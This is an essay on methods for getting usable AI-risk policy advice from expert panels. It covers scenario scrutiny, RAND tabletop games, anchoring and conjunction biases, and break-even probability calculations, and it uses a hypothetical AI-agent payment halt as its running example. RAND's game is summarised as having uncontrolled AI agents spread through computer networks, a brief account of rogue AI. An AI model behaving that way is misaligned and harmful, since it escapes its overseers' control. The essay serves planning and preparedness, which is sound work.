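Scenario scrutiny is the AI Futures Project's name for testing a policy by writing a plausible story in which it makes the world better. The writer has to ask "what happens next?" at every step. Scenario planning explores several futures, while scenario scrutiny follows a single proposal until it succeeds or fails. This method produced the example of liability law, which turned out to be irrelevant in a race between AI developers.

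Some proposals turn out to be vague as soon as someone tries to describe them concretely. The Project gives the example of a call for the democratic, multinational development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do intellectual work across the board at least as well as people. When asked to describe a day in the life of such an effort, the person calling for it may discover that they had only a good feeling about democracy, and can then work out what they meant.

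Other proposals, such as retraining programmes, depend on a comparison with the past, when many workers replaced by machines moved to new kinds of job. The AI Futures Project concludes that retraining is a bad proposal for a scenario in which AI does all knowledge work. It asks where the workers would go and, if they took up manual trades, how long automated researchers would need to build robots that do those too.

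The economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey disagreed and expected retraining to help more if AI progress was rapid. The disagreement is partly about the scenario, since the economists expected well over half of adults to still be working or looking for work in 2030. But they could also answer the survey with a number, without naming the jobs people would retrain for. An economist who had to write the story would have to name some of those jobs, and a ministry could then check whether AI was already learning to do them.

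Stating a goal can leave a similar gap. The essayist Gwern Branwen has asked people who want America to beat China to AGI what they would do after winning. China would presumably start its own crash programme and might catch up within a year. America could attack the Chinese laboratories, license the technology to Beijing or simply enjoy a year of rapid growth. These options lead to very different worlds, and the goal of winning the race doesn't specify which one to pursue.

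The most useful question for the payment system is probably the Project's check on incentives, "Is the world in equilibrium?", which asks whether everyone in the story is already doing what serves them best, given what the others are doing. For example, the approval rule for large payments would require banks to pay staff to approve them, so some banks would tell their agents to split large payments into small ones below the limit. By March 2028 the rule might cover hardly any payments. When the faulty update arrives, the agents repeatedly send thousands of small payments, and no person sees any of them until accounts are empty.

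An expert who has written that paragraph will propose a different rule, which might require approval once the total an agent sends in an hour passes a limit. Unlike the old rule, this one can be triggered by a payment that a bank has split into pieces.

One reader of the Project's post objected to checking incentives because governments often act out of pride or whim, citing American tariffs. The Project accepts that people can fail to act in their own interests, through ignorance or an inability to coordinate, but wants the writer to explain why they do. Self-interest is a fairly safe assumption for banks and software suppliers, but less so for heads of state, so a story about them needs more than one version.

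A larger problem is that the person who writes the story usually favours the policy. A skilled writer can make almost any policy succeed in a story by having everyone else cooperate. The AI Futures Project treats a plausible success story as necessary but not sufficient for supporting a policy, and suggests that readers challenge the story with "what if?" questions. An organiser can go further by having the proposal's opponents write the next step whenever the story depends on how a bank, a foreign government or a criminal responds.

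Detailed stories also make the advice hard to find. A minister can take in a list of principles at a glance, but has to read a story to the end and cannot tell from the text which details the policy depends on. Writing a detailed story can also make the expert too confident in it. The organiser should therefore ask for the proposal separately, in a few lines, after the expert has finished the story.

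### A pause that needed inspectors first

The best worked example of scenario scrutiny comes from the AI Futures Project. Its writers were drafting a scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development before either has a "superhuman coder", an AI that outdoes the best human programmers. They had to explain how each country would know that the other had stopped. A robust agreement would need verification technology, much of which did not exist.

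They added an earlier episode to the story, an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", named after the American programme that hurried COVID-19 vaccines into production. They say this changed both the story and their view of what governments should do now. They had proposed negotiating a pause, but now proposed spending money on verification first and negotiating afterwards.

An arms control specialist might have quickly told them this, since negotiators have argued about inspection for as long as there have been arms treaties. But many people call for a pause without saying how anyone would verify it, and having to put events in order exposed that omission. Order and timing are the parts of a proposal that a list of recommendations most easily leaves out, because a list can present the treaty and the technology as if both could start on the same day.

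The AI Futures Project published the finished scenario, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. It recommends what its six writers call Plan A. In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. All AI research becomes public, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, and superintelligence does not arrive until 2040. The countries also enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", a term adapted from nuclear deterrence in which "compute" means the computing power that AI needs.

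The plan came to depend heavily on verification, which the early draft had overlooked. Openness about research is meant to let other countries see what is being done and enforce limits. One supplement sets out how to verify the agreement, and another deals with covert AI projects, the obvious way for a country to cheat. These changes can't all be credited to scenario scrutiny, because the Project also ran tabletop exercises and talked to people at leading AI companies, policymakers and national security specialists.

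Plan A is far more specific than most proposals on AI. It names the parties, gives the steps in order, and has supplements on security, economics and how fast AI should become more capable. The Project compares it with four alternative plans, so a reader who rejects the deal with China can consider other options.

The writers chose 2029 partly because a story has to happen at some time, but they would like to see something like Plan A soon, because they don't know how much time is left. An official who took 2029 as the recommended start would be misreading them. They also say that the plan's adoption is a recommendation and only its later effects are a prediction. So the story assumes that two rival governments sign and largely keep an agreement, and a reader who doubts that will need the supplement on the plan's assumptions more than the story.

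Plan A was written by a team of six and has more than a dozen supplements. Few panels have time for that much work, but the Project thinks even a one-page scenario is better than none.

### Two hours in the Situation Room

Having other people play the other characters in a story can stop those characters from being obliging. The AI Futures Project finds its tabletop exercise useful for this because players who pursue the goals of their assigned roles keep the story roughly in equilibrium. Someone playing a bank, for example, will find the loophole in the approval rule without being prompted.

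RAND has run the largest published set of such games on advanced AI, called Infinite Potential. Smith and colleagues describe the one about rogue AI agents. Ten to sixteen people, chosen for their careers and experience, act as members of the National Security Council for two hours with no preparation, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. In the first turn, they receive intelligence reports about a cyberattack that nobody can trace. In the second, set about a week later, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents are responsible and are spreading through the world's computer networks. In each turn, the players discuss options their fictional staff have prepared and recommend a course of action to the President.

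Note-takers record the discussion. The researchers then look across several runs for the questions players tried to answer, the capabilities they wished they had, and the *playbooks* (response plans) they thought somebody should write. In the four runs of this game, three requests stood out. The table compares Smith and colleagues' summary of them with the elements of a specific proposal.

| What players asked for | Who acts | What they do | When or at what trigger | Cost |
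|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid analysis of AI systems and cyberattacks | Unsettled, perhaps government together with AI companies | Understand the AI model, judge the threat, help trace the attack, devise countermeasures | Develop it before a crisis and use it quickly during one | None given |
| Tougher critical infrastructure | None given | Provide secure communications and backup systems | Build them beforehand and use them in a large cyberattack | None given |
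| A detailed response plan | The US government | Find compromised systems, including robots, then track them and shut them down | Write it before a crisis and use it whoever is to blame | None given |

The players were clearer about what to do than about who would do it or what it would cost. They were unsure what form the analysis capability should take, and many pointed out that most AI talent works in private companies. A minister could not budget for any of the three as they stand. But the players had only two hours, and a summary of four discussions may leave out details that individual players offered. RAND designed the games to find out what needs preparing, and Girven, who works on them, describes the goal as preparedness rather than prediction. RAND's researchers plan to compare more runs before they judge which policies are best.

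The content of the requests matters as much as their precision. RAND's first turn does not name the attacker, and players came away wanting better ways to identify attackers. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs of a game about AI and biological threats, with 119 participants. Those players asked for monitoring of how dangerous capabilities spread, biological surveillance with early warning, and more intelligence and counterintelligence. The European officials in Shamir and colleagues' exercises wanted to be able to evaluate a model without relying on its developer.

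All of these are requests for more information. They may well be justified, since governments know little about advanced AI, but anyone would ask for the same after two hours of making decisions without all the facts. An organiser who wants other kinds of proposal could run one session in which the players know exactly what has happened and still have to deal with it.

*Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) covers 26 more games, held between April 2025 and May 2026. Players from government, business and civil society faced either an economic crisis or a scenario designed for business and civil society. In nearly every game, they warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers very quickly and that existing safety nets might be inadequate. RAND's main conclusion is that the disruption "could outpace every tool the government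 currently has to respond".

Agreement across that many games is better evidence than agreement in a single workshop. But the players agreed on a diagnosis, which the scenarios partly supplied because each game began with AGI already causing disruption. A finance ministry could read it and still not know whether to extend unemployment insurance or start a public jobs programme. The Threshold 2030 conference had a similar result.

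Games seem to be more useful for developing proposals than for producing finished ones. In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) drew on five RAND exercises, a literature review, and interviews with people in business and civil society to develop a framework for how such groups could help manage AI risks. A central bank could do this on a small scale by phoning each player a week after the game and asking them to complete one proposal they made in it.

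### A day with a panel

None of the three procedures requires the experts to state a cost, although a premortem can reveal that a proposal was too expensive and a player may object to the cost, so the organiser has to ask for it. The simplest way is a form with a box for each element of the proposal: who acts, what they do, from what date, at what trigger, at what cost and who pays. A rough range is enough for the cost, and "I don't know" is better than a blank because the organiser then knows which specialist to call.

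A central bank with a dozen experts for one day might proceed as follows. The timings are guesses, and nobody has tested the sequence as a whole.

| Time | What the experts do | What the organiser collects |
|---|---|---|
| 9.00 | Read the assumed payment halt and an account of a real outage | Questions about unclear details |
| 9.45 | Alone, answer the conditional scenario question on the form | At least two proposals from each expert |
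| 10.45 | Choose four proposals as a group, favouring variety | The rejected proposals, kept on file |
| 11.15 | Assume that each of the four has failed, write down reasons alone, then work out remedies together | Reasons, remedies and one cause from each person's own organisation |
| 13.30 | In pairs, write a page on what happens after the government adopts one of the proposals, while another pair decides how banks, suppliers and criminals respond | Four short stories, each with the point at which the proposal first ran into trouble |
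| 15.00 | Play the halt from the supplier's first report, with the four proposals in force | Decisions that nobody had the authority or information to take |
| 16.15 | Fill in the form again for each proposal, including the cost | Four revised proposals |

The first forms are worth keeping because the central bank can compare them with the last ones to see which boxes were filled in during the day and which were still empty at half past four.

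## Keeping an assumption from becoming a belief

Suppose every member of the payment panel arrives thinking a week-long halt in 2028 has a 1% chance. They spend the day explaining how the country came to be so unprepared, describing empty cash machines, and playing bankers who split large payments into small ones. If the organiser then asked for the probability again, the panel would probably give a higher figure, even though they had learned little about how often AI agents fail.

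A central bank that trusts the second figure may spend too much on this one danger. Its experts may also have stopped thinking about other dangers, so that all their proposals fit the halt they imagined. Psychologists have measured the change in probability estimates many times. There is less research on how imagining a scenario narrows people's ideas, and the best-known experiments on it involved designers rather than policy experts.

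### Imagining an event makes it seem likelier

Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 undergraduates to imagine the result of the coming US presidential election. Those who imagined Jimmy Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than did those who imagined Gerald Ford winning. Another 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for the reigning college football champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but imagining made no difference to their predictions of its wins and losses. Estimates of a specific quantity may therefore be harder to sway.

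Carroll also had some students explain the event they had imagined, and they answered no differently from students who had only imagined it. So an organiser probably can't avoid the effect by skipping the premortem's question about causes and going straight to remedies.

Carroll's explanation is the *availability heuristic*, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. This usually works because common events are easier to recall than rare ones, but it fails when an example comes to mind easily for some other reason, such as having spent an hour picturing it. Judgments of small probabilities seem to be vulnerable too. *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* describes experiments in which mock jurors considered a defendant's claim that a DNA match was a coincidence. They gave the claim more weight when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA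 would also match.

Explaining why an event might happen can make people think it likelier, even when they know it is hypothetical. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes a 1977 experiment in which people read the case histories of psychiatric patients and explained why a patient might later have, for example, committed suicide or given money to the Peace Corps. The participants knew the researchers had invented the event, but they still came to think it likelier. In another study, people who had explained a social theory remained more confident in it a week later.

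Koehler (1991) reviewed this research in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* and concluded that imagining or explaining a hypothesis raises people's confidence in it by making them temporarily treat it as true. While they do, they look for evidence that fits it, interpret unclear evidence in its favour and neglect the alternatives. For instance, an expert who has assumed a faulty update will remember the updates that went wrong and forget the thousands that didn't. If Koehler is right, any task that requires people to treat a hypothesis as true is enough to raise their confidence in it, and a conditional scenario question is such a task.

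Zhao and colleagues found that Princeton students who supposed Clinton had won one state barely changed their estimates for a second. This is compatible with Koehler's concern, which was whether people come to believe a supposition rather than what they infer from it. A panel could have both problems, and end the day overrating the chance of a halt without having thought hard about what a halt would involve.

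### Detail that feels like evidence

Two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all. In symbols, P(A and B) ≤ P(A). People who judge the combination likelier commit the *conjunction fallacy*.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, the psychologists who named the conjunction fallacy, found it among professional forecasters in 1982. One group judged the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another judged the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off. The second group gave the higher probability, although two events together cannot be more likely than one of them alone. The invasion provided a reason for the break, which made the scenario more convincing.

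This is a problem for an organiser who has followed the advice to settle every detail that could change an expert's proposals. Suppose that any week-long halt to payments has a 1% chance, and that five details of the story (a faulty update, a single supplier, a date just before payday, 18 hours' warning and empty cash machines by the fourth day) each have an even chance of being right, given the halt and the details before it. The full story then has a probability of 1% × (1/2)⁵, or about 0.03%. Readers will probably still find it easier to believe than the statement that payments might stop for a week.

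The scenario's details are worth keeping, because without them the experts answer different questions. But the organiser should ask for the probability of any halt of at least seven days, never the probability of the detailed scenario.

Detail can also limit what people propose. David Jansson and Steven Smith showed in 1991 that engineers who saw an example design before starting tended to copy its features, even those the instructions had ruled out. The release of Auto-GPT may similarly have led the AI Pathways workshop, held soon afterward, to focus on self-improving agents.

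Starting the panel's day with an account of a real outage carries the same risk. A real outage is less stereotyped than a hooded hacker, but if it began with a software fault, the experts may propose remedies only for software faults. The organiser could use two short accounts with different causes, or let the experts write their first proposals before reading any account.

### Canada at 158%

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent almost twenty years collecting experts' predictions about politics and economics, tested scenario exercises on some of those experts. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports the results. It divides experts into hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything, and foxes, who draw on many ideas and doubt grand theories. The foxes generally predicted better.

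In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins describes an exercise in which the experts considered whether Canada would break up. When they answered the simple question, their probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to 100%, as they should. Tetlock then divided the outcomes into detailed paths, with different election and referendum results, economic conditions and levels of bitterness. The probabilities for these paths added up to 158% on average, and to 209% among the foxes.

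This can happen even when each estimate looks reasonable. Someone who puts the chance of a break-up at 10% might consider eight ways it could happen and give each 5% because each seems possible, for a total of 40%. Tetlock, quoted in Econlib (2006), says that vivid images and plausible plots make it "increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus".

Imagining a scenario can make it seem more likely, and an AI risk panel has nearly every feature that made this effect stronger. According to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of *Expert Political Judgment*, the effect was larger among specialists than among well-informed outsiders, larger for scenarios of change than for scenarios in which things stayed the same, and larger for more detailed scenarios. It was also larger among "foxes", the more open-minded experts, which is particularly inconvenient because an organiser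 who wants good advice will try to recruit open-minded people.

Making the estimates add up again did not restore the foxes' accuracy. When Tetlock pointed out the inconsistency, the hedgehogs mostly returned to their original estimates. The foxes kept the relative odds they had formed during the exercise, and their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level because the exercise had raised their estimates for events that did not happen.

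LeCompte calls the evidence on accuracy limited. The experts in the exercise also had to put a number on every path, which a conditional scenario question doesn't require. An organiser who asks for remedies without asking for these numbers avoids the arithmetical error, but may not prevent the change in belief behind it.

Professional training doesn't seem to prevent the error. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* compared intelligence analysts who had just learned a standard method for testing several hypotheses against the evidence with analysts who had not. Both groups tended to give the parts of an event a higher total probability than the whole, which is called an *unpacking effect*. Those who used the method were slightly less accurate and less consistent than the others. Correcting the analysts' numbers afterwards and combining them did help.

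### Scenario training that helped

Tetlock's later research is more encouraging. From 2011 to 2015, the Good Judgment Project, a team that included Tetlock, competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by US intelligence agencies. In the first year, the team randomly assigned volunteers to training in scenarios, training in probability or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes.

*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen et al., 2016) reports that scenario training improved accuracy by 11% and probability training by 10%, compared with no training, and found no difference between the two courses. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar et al., 2014) analysed data from the same year and found that both courses helped, but probability training helped more.

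The second finding is probably the better guide because Mellers and colleagues compared the two courses across more than a thousand people, so they could detect a smaller difference. Chang and colleagues' comparison covered 384 people, including those without training, who had each answered more than 30 questions. Mellers and colleagues also give separate scores for people who worked alone, people who worked alone but saw others' forecasts, and teams, at three stages in the life of a question. Probability training did better than scenario training in eight of these nine comparisons and tied in the other. Scenario training did better than no training in six, tied in two and did worse in one.

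The course's benefit would still be surprising if scenarios simply inflated people's probabilities. What the course taught may explain it. Forecasters learned to imagine new futures and draw decision trees, but the course also warned them against the errors Tetlock had found in the earlier exercises, which were predicting too much change and giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Because the researchers tested the course as a whole, we can't tell whether the scenarios or the warnings helped.

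Probability training covered overconfidence and averaging several estimates. It also taught people to start from a *reference class*, a set of similar past events, and ask how often the outcome happened. In the second year the team merged the two courses. By the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used. Those who used reference classes were more accurate, but considering "wildcards, accidents, and black swans" had no significant link to accuracy. The forecasters chose which principles to use, so these results are only correlations.

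The tournament questions stayed open for about three months on average, and forecasters could see their scores. Experts on AI catastrophe rarely find out whether they were right, so they may benefit less from training. But the training takes little effort to provide. The central bank could send its panel a short course a week in advance, with a list of past payment outages as a reference class and a reminder that the routes to a halt can't together be more likely than the halt itself.

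### Losing the "if"

People other than the experts can also forget that a scenario is hypothetical. In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) complained that this had happened throughout whole debates about technology. He was writing about nanotechnology, which works with matter at close to the scale of molecules, and about hopes that it would greatly extend human abilities or lifespans.

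Nordmann criticizes sentences that begin with something that might become possible and end with a consequence that needs attention now. By the end, the speaker treats the possibility as inevitable, and "an imagined future overwhelms the present". Nordmann calls this foreshortening the conditional.

The clearest example concerns ageing. It is reasonable to say that if we could ever stop people from ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. But some speakers drop the "if" and accuse anyone who doubts the research of complicity in murder now. They have turned a question about an imaginary future into a duty to fund laboratories today.

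Nordmann objects to this partly because it rests on credulity and partly because ethical concern is limited, so people who devote it to remote futures neglect technologies that are already changing their lives. Nordmann also argues that some of the questions make no sense, since we cannot know what would matter to people so different from us.

Two philosophers defended speculation. Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that if ethicists had to avoid far-fetched scenarios, science would go ahead without guidance and some of the ethicists' most important projects would be impossible. Roache thought ethicists should concentrate on what is most valuable, and pointed out that an extremely harmful outcome can justify preparation even when it is very unlikely. Armin Grunwald suggested in 2010 that much of this work was better understood as exploration, in which people may discuss remote futures as long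 as they also examine how much anyone can know about them.

AI is a good test because one of Nordmann's own examples was about it. Some futurologists had argued that if machines came to act more independently, we would have to change criminal law to hold the machines responsible. Nearly two decades later, AI agents have largely met that condition, but the conclusion still doesn't follow, because a court could hold the developer, the user or the bank that deployed the agent responsible instead. Waiting until the technology arrived would have saved some effort, but checking whether the conclusion followed from the condition would have exposed the mistake in 2007.

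Nordmann also distrusted extrapolating from past progress, but progress in AI has weakened this part of his argument. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), treats trends in computing power and in the gains from larger models as useful evidence for near-term decisions. The biosecurity panel expected AI to match expert virologists on a troubleshooting test only after 2030, but a model had already done so, and an official who had reserved attention for present technologies would have been late to respond.

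The RAND report has an example of the pattern Nordmann describes. It says that some credible forecasters expect AGI within one to four years, and that if they are right, institutions would have to prepare much faster or events might overtake them. It calls this possibility "an argument for urgency". How much urgency depends on how likely those forecasters are to be right, which the sentence leaves out.

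Elsewhere, however, the RAND paper does treat the assumption as open to question. It recommends naming observable events that would prompt a government to reconsider its plans, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own. Nordmann allows conditionals of this sort. He accepts a warning that the Netherlands will be under water if current warming continues, because it makes people ask whether the warming will continue and whether they can stop it.

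The assumption may also get lost when the results are passed on. The players in RAND's economic games knew that each game began with AGI already causing disruption, but a minister who reads only the resulting warning in a briefing note may not know that.

### Probability questions have anchors too

Organisers can't avoid this problem by asking only how likely the risk is, because people's answers to probability questions also depend on what they have just read.

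Sarma and colleagues report that different framings of the same definition of AGI can move experts' estimates of its arrival by 10 to 15 years. Different definitions have an even larger effect. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that could outperform people at every task was 2047, and the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. The second date has to include the time businesses take to adopt the machines, but 69 years is a long time for that. Many forecasters have since moved their dates much earlier, so the gap between the two dates is now more informative than either one.

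Example numbers can have a similar influence. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the public's estimates of the chance of human extinction changed greatly with the example odds shown in the survey. Most people have little sense of the difference between one in a thousand and one in a million, so they probably base their estimates on whatever odds they have just seen. The Institute suspected that economists in its own survey may have done this too.

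The 1% that each member of the payment panel wrote down on arrival is therefore an imperfect measure of what they believed. If the form had offered "for example, 20%", the figures would probably have been higher. The organiser should leave out examples, or show everyone the same wide range of odds, from one in two to one in a million. It also helps to ask the question in two ways, such as the chance of a halt by the end of 2028 and the year by which a halt becomes as likely as not. Experts whose two answers conflict can then reconcile them before the scenario adds to the confusion.

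The details of a conditional scenario also anchor experts' answers. If the question assumes a seven-day halt, experts will tend to propose emergency plans that last about a week. If the bank needs to know how long its offline payment scheme should run, it can ask half the panel about a three-day halt and the other half about a three-week halt, then see how far the proposals differ.

### Before, during and after the panel

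A few days before they see the scenario, the experts should privately write down how likely they think the broad event is. Experiments by Wakslak and colleagues suggest that asking on the same day might make their proposals vaguer. The experts shouldn't rely on memory instead of a written record, because according to LeCompte, Tetlock's experts remembered their past forecasts as more accurate than they had been.

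**It helps to use at least two opposed scenarios.** Hirt and Markman ran three experiments in which people explained one or two possible outcomes of an event, then estimated what would happen. Explaining a second outcome removed the bias toward the first, even when the two were not opposites, as long as people found the second plausible. This seems to have reminded people that the result was hard to predict, and they went on to consider outcomes that nobody had mentioned.

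One scenario should describe a 2028 in which the agents work well, perhaps because suppliers test their updates on a few banks first, and the experts should say what the central bank ought to do in that world too. They might recommend letting agents handle more payments, or realise that a rule from the halt scenario would be an expensive nuisance. Two scenarios that both end in a halt help the bank plan for different causes, but they won't keep the assumption from becoming a belief, because the panel will still spend the whole day on halts.

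Two or three scenarios without probabilities are probably safer than a dozen with them. Considering many paths made experts less accurate in Tetlock's exercises, but Hirt and Markman's participants explained only two outcomes and did not have to assign probabilities to a whole tree of them, which may account for the different results.

Each proposal on the form should have a box beginning "Assuming that", which restates the assumption. This statement should stay with the proposal in the final report, the summary and any press release. The organiser can also ask whether the expert would still want the measure if the assumption were false.

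| Proposal | Assuming that | Still worth having if no agent ever halts payments? |
|---|---|---|
| Banks let customers spend a fixed sum offline each week | Shops can't take cards for several days | Yes, because floods and power cuts can also stop cards |
| A person must approve payments once an agent's hourly total passes a limit | Agents can send large sums without a person's approval | Possibly, if it also catches fraud and ordinary errors |
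| A duty officer watches agents day and night | Agents can fail too quickly for banks to react | No |

These answers are invented, and a real panel might dispute them. Leaving out the scenario's assumption would do the most damage in the last row. "Experts call for a duty officer to watch AI agents" sounds like advice for the present, but the experts meant it for a world in which agents had already proved dangerous.

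The organiser should repeat the probability question in the same words at the end of the day and again about a week later, since the effect of explaining an event can last that long. Identical wording matters because any bias in the question then affects all the answers, and the change between them is more informative than the figures themselves. An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the scenario had no effect, because people may repeat the number they remember. If the panel is large enough, the organiser can ask a random half for their first estimate only at the end of the day and compare those estimates with the other half's original figures.

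An expert may have a good reason to raise their estimate of how likely a halt is, such as learning during the day that 20 of the country's 40 banks let agents send any sum without approval. The organiser should ask anyone whose estimate has changed to name the fact that changed it. If most of the panel's estimates have risen and nobody can name such a fact, the central bank should use the first set of estimates.

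Scoblic and Tetlock (2021) recommend using scenarios to describe plausible futures and probabilities to judge how likely each one is. Having the same people do both in one afternoon is risky, given what happened to the foxes. A central bank with the resources could have one group write proposals for the assumed halt and put the probability question to another group that has never read the scenario.

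## Weighing proposals by how likely each scenario is

When one group has written proposals for an assumed halt in payments and another has estimated how likely a halt is, the central bank still has to combine the two. The experts who wrote the proposals spent a day treating the halt as certain, but the bank has to pay for the proposals even though payments will probably keep working.

### Three views of the numbers

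Sarma and colleagues at RAND recommend that planners concentrate on scenarios that are plausible, serious and hard to cope with, especially those nobody has prepared for, rather than argue about exact odds. They compare this with defence planning, in which a government prepares for a conflict over Taiwan or another attack like 11 September 2001 even if it thinks the event unlikely. They consider specific predictions of when AGI will arrive weak evidence, partly because an analysis of 95 AI predictions found experts' predictions indistinguishable from non-experts'.

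This is good advice for writing plans, which take little more than staff time, but it is less helpful for buying things. A defence ministry can write a plan for every contingency, but it can't buy ships for all of them, so it needs at least a rough idea of the odds to choose. Sarma and colleagues don't reject numbers altogether. They complain that an official who learns that an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a given action would change that chance. They want forecasters to answer conditional questions instead.

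Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, go further, arguing in a 2024 essay that estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction are too unreliable to guide policy. A forecaster can find a probability by counting similar past events, as a car insurer does, or by calculating from a tested theory, as astronomers do for an asteroid's path. Neither is possible for extinction by AI, so the estimates are personal judgments expressed as numbers.

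They also doubt that forecasting tournaments can show who is good at estimating tiny probabilities, and the arithmetic supports this. Tournaments usually score forecasts by squaring the gap between the forecast and the outcome. Someone who says 1% when the true chance is 0.1% loses an extra 0.000081 points on average. Someone who says 60% when the true chance is 50% loses an extra 0.01, over a hundred times as much. Yet the first forecaster's estimate is ten times too high, which could easily reverse a decision about whether to spend money on the risk.

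The objection is strongest for events with no precedent. It is weaker for a payment system outage, because the central bank can use the record of short outages to estimate how likely a longer one is, even if no AI agent caused any of them.

The Forecasting Research Institute asks for numerical forecasts anyway, including forecasts of what would happen if a government adopted a particular policy. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), two of whom worked on the institute's survey of economists, made the case earlier in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. They accept that ordinary forecasting tournaments work poorly for extinction risks, because nobody can score a forecast for 2050 in time to use it. They propose *reciprocal scoring* instead. The organiser randomly assigns accurate forecasters to separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median answer. The teams learn within days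 how well they did, and they can judge policies this way as well as events.

Karger and colleagues call this a silver standard because it measures agreement among careful people, so a mistake they share would score well. For instance, two teams drawn from the biosecurity panel would have predicted each other's error about AI and virology quite accurately.

### Expected net benefit

The usual way to combine proposals with probabilities is to calculate each measure's *expected net benefit*, which is the loss it would avert in each scenario, weighted by how likely the scenario is, minus what the measure costs:

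Expected net benefit = p₁B₁ + p₂B₂ + … − C

Here p₁ is the probability of the first scenario, B₁ is the loss that the measure would avert in it, and C is the cost, which the country pays whatever happens. Each probability is conditional on the government adopting nothing new. Otherwise the calculation would show no benefit from a rule that prevents outages, because the rule would already have lowered their probability.

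Suppose the central bank has three proposals. One would require every bank to keep a fallback system that can send payments without AI agents. Another would ban AI agents from making payments. The third would make banks report every incident in which an agent misbehaves. The central bank's second group puts the chance of no outage at 80%, of a one-day outage at 15% and of a week-long outage at 5%. The figures in the table are invented and in billions of dollars.

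| Measure | Loss averted in a one-day outage | Loss averted in a week-long outage | Cost | Net benefit, assuming the week-long outage | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required fallback system | 2 | 30 | 1 | 29 | 0.8 |
| Ban on agents | 5 | 80 | 6 | 74 | −1.25 |
| Incident reporting | 1 | 4 | 0.2 | 3.8 | 0.15 |

For the fallback system, the calculation is 0.15 × 2 + 0.05 × 30 − 1 = 0.8. For the ban, it is 0.15 × 5 + 0.05 × 80 − 6 = −1.25.

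Experts who assume the week-long outage would recommend the ban by a wide margin, and they would be right within that scenario. But weighting each scenario by its probability makes the ban the worst of the three proposals, and worse than adopting nothing. The ban costs $6 billion every year, including the four years out of five with no outage to prevent.

The costs and the probabilities have to cover the same period. If the fallback system costs $1 billion once and lasts ten years, the bank should compare that sum with the expected losses from outages over those ten years.

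The table also treats each measure as if the bank would adopt it alone. Two measures together may be worth less than the sum of their separate benefits, because both may avert the same loss. If incident reporting averts a loss of 4 in a week-long outage on its own but only 2 when the bank has a working fallback, adding the reporting rule to the fallback raises the total by 0.05 instead of 0.15. A panel that recommends a package should therefore estimate what each measure adds to the others.

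The chance that politicians will agree to a measure is separate from the chance that a scenario will occur. The economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave the United States a less than 1% chance of adopting a policy similar to the basic income or the job guarantee by the end of 2026, and a 15% chance of adopting one similar to the public AI programme. An adviser deciding what to campaign for should take these odds into account, but a government deciding whether to adopt the policy should not, because it makes that decision itself.

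### How likely is likely enough?

Nobody on the panel can really know that a week-long outage has a 5% chance rather than 4% or 7%. The central bank can avoid the argument by working backwards to the *break-even probability*, at which a measure's expected benefit equals its cost, and then asking only whether the real probability is higher or lower. With a single scenario, this is the cost divided by the loss averted. With the one-day outage as well, the fallback system breaks even when

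0.15 × 2 + 30p − 1 = 0

which gives a p of about 2.3%. The same method gives 1.25% for incident reporting and about 6.6% for the ban.

A measure that pays for itself may still be worse than another, so the bank also needs to know the probabilities at which one measure becomes better than the next. The ban costs $5 billion more than the fallback, but it averts $50 billion more in a week-long outage and $3 billion more in a one-day outage. If a one-day outage has a 15% chance, the ban is the better choice when 50p exceeds 5 − 0.15 × 3, where p is the probability of a week-long outage, or when p is above about 9%.

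| Chance of a week-long outage (one-day outage held at 15%) | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 1.25% | None of the three |
| 1.25% to 2.5% | Incident reporting |
| 2.5% to about 9% | Required fallback system |
| Above about 9% | Ban on agents |

Forecasters who say 3% and 8% disagree by a factor of nearly three but would choose the same measure. The probability of the one-day outage affects the choice even less. The ban would overtake the fallback at 10% if that probability were zero and at about 8% if it were 30%.

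This example uses 5%, but the members of the payment panel wrote down 1% when they arrived. At 1%, none of the three measures is worth its cost. If a day spent imagining the halt had raised the panel's estimate to 5%, that change alone would have justified spending a billion dollars, so it matters which estimate the bank uses.

Errors in a proposal's estimated benefit matter as much as errors in the scenario's probability. If the fallback would avert only $15 billion in a week-long outage instead of $30 billion, its expected net benefit falls from $0.8 billion to $0.05 billion, the same as if the outage were half as likely. The bank can test a fallback system in a weekend drill, which may be a better use of money than a second panel to estimate the odds of an outage.

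Sarma and colleagues point out that officials who accept the same forecasts may still decide differently because their values differ. Suppose the central bank counts each dollar lost in a week-long outage as two, because poor households run out of food and people may stop trusting banks. It will then act as if the outage had a 10% chance, and prefer the ban. An official who explains the ban that way is making a judgment about hardship, which the public can debate without expertise in AI.

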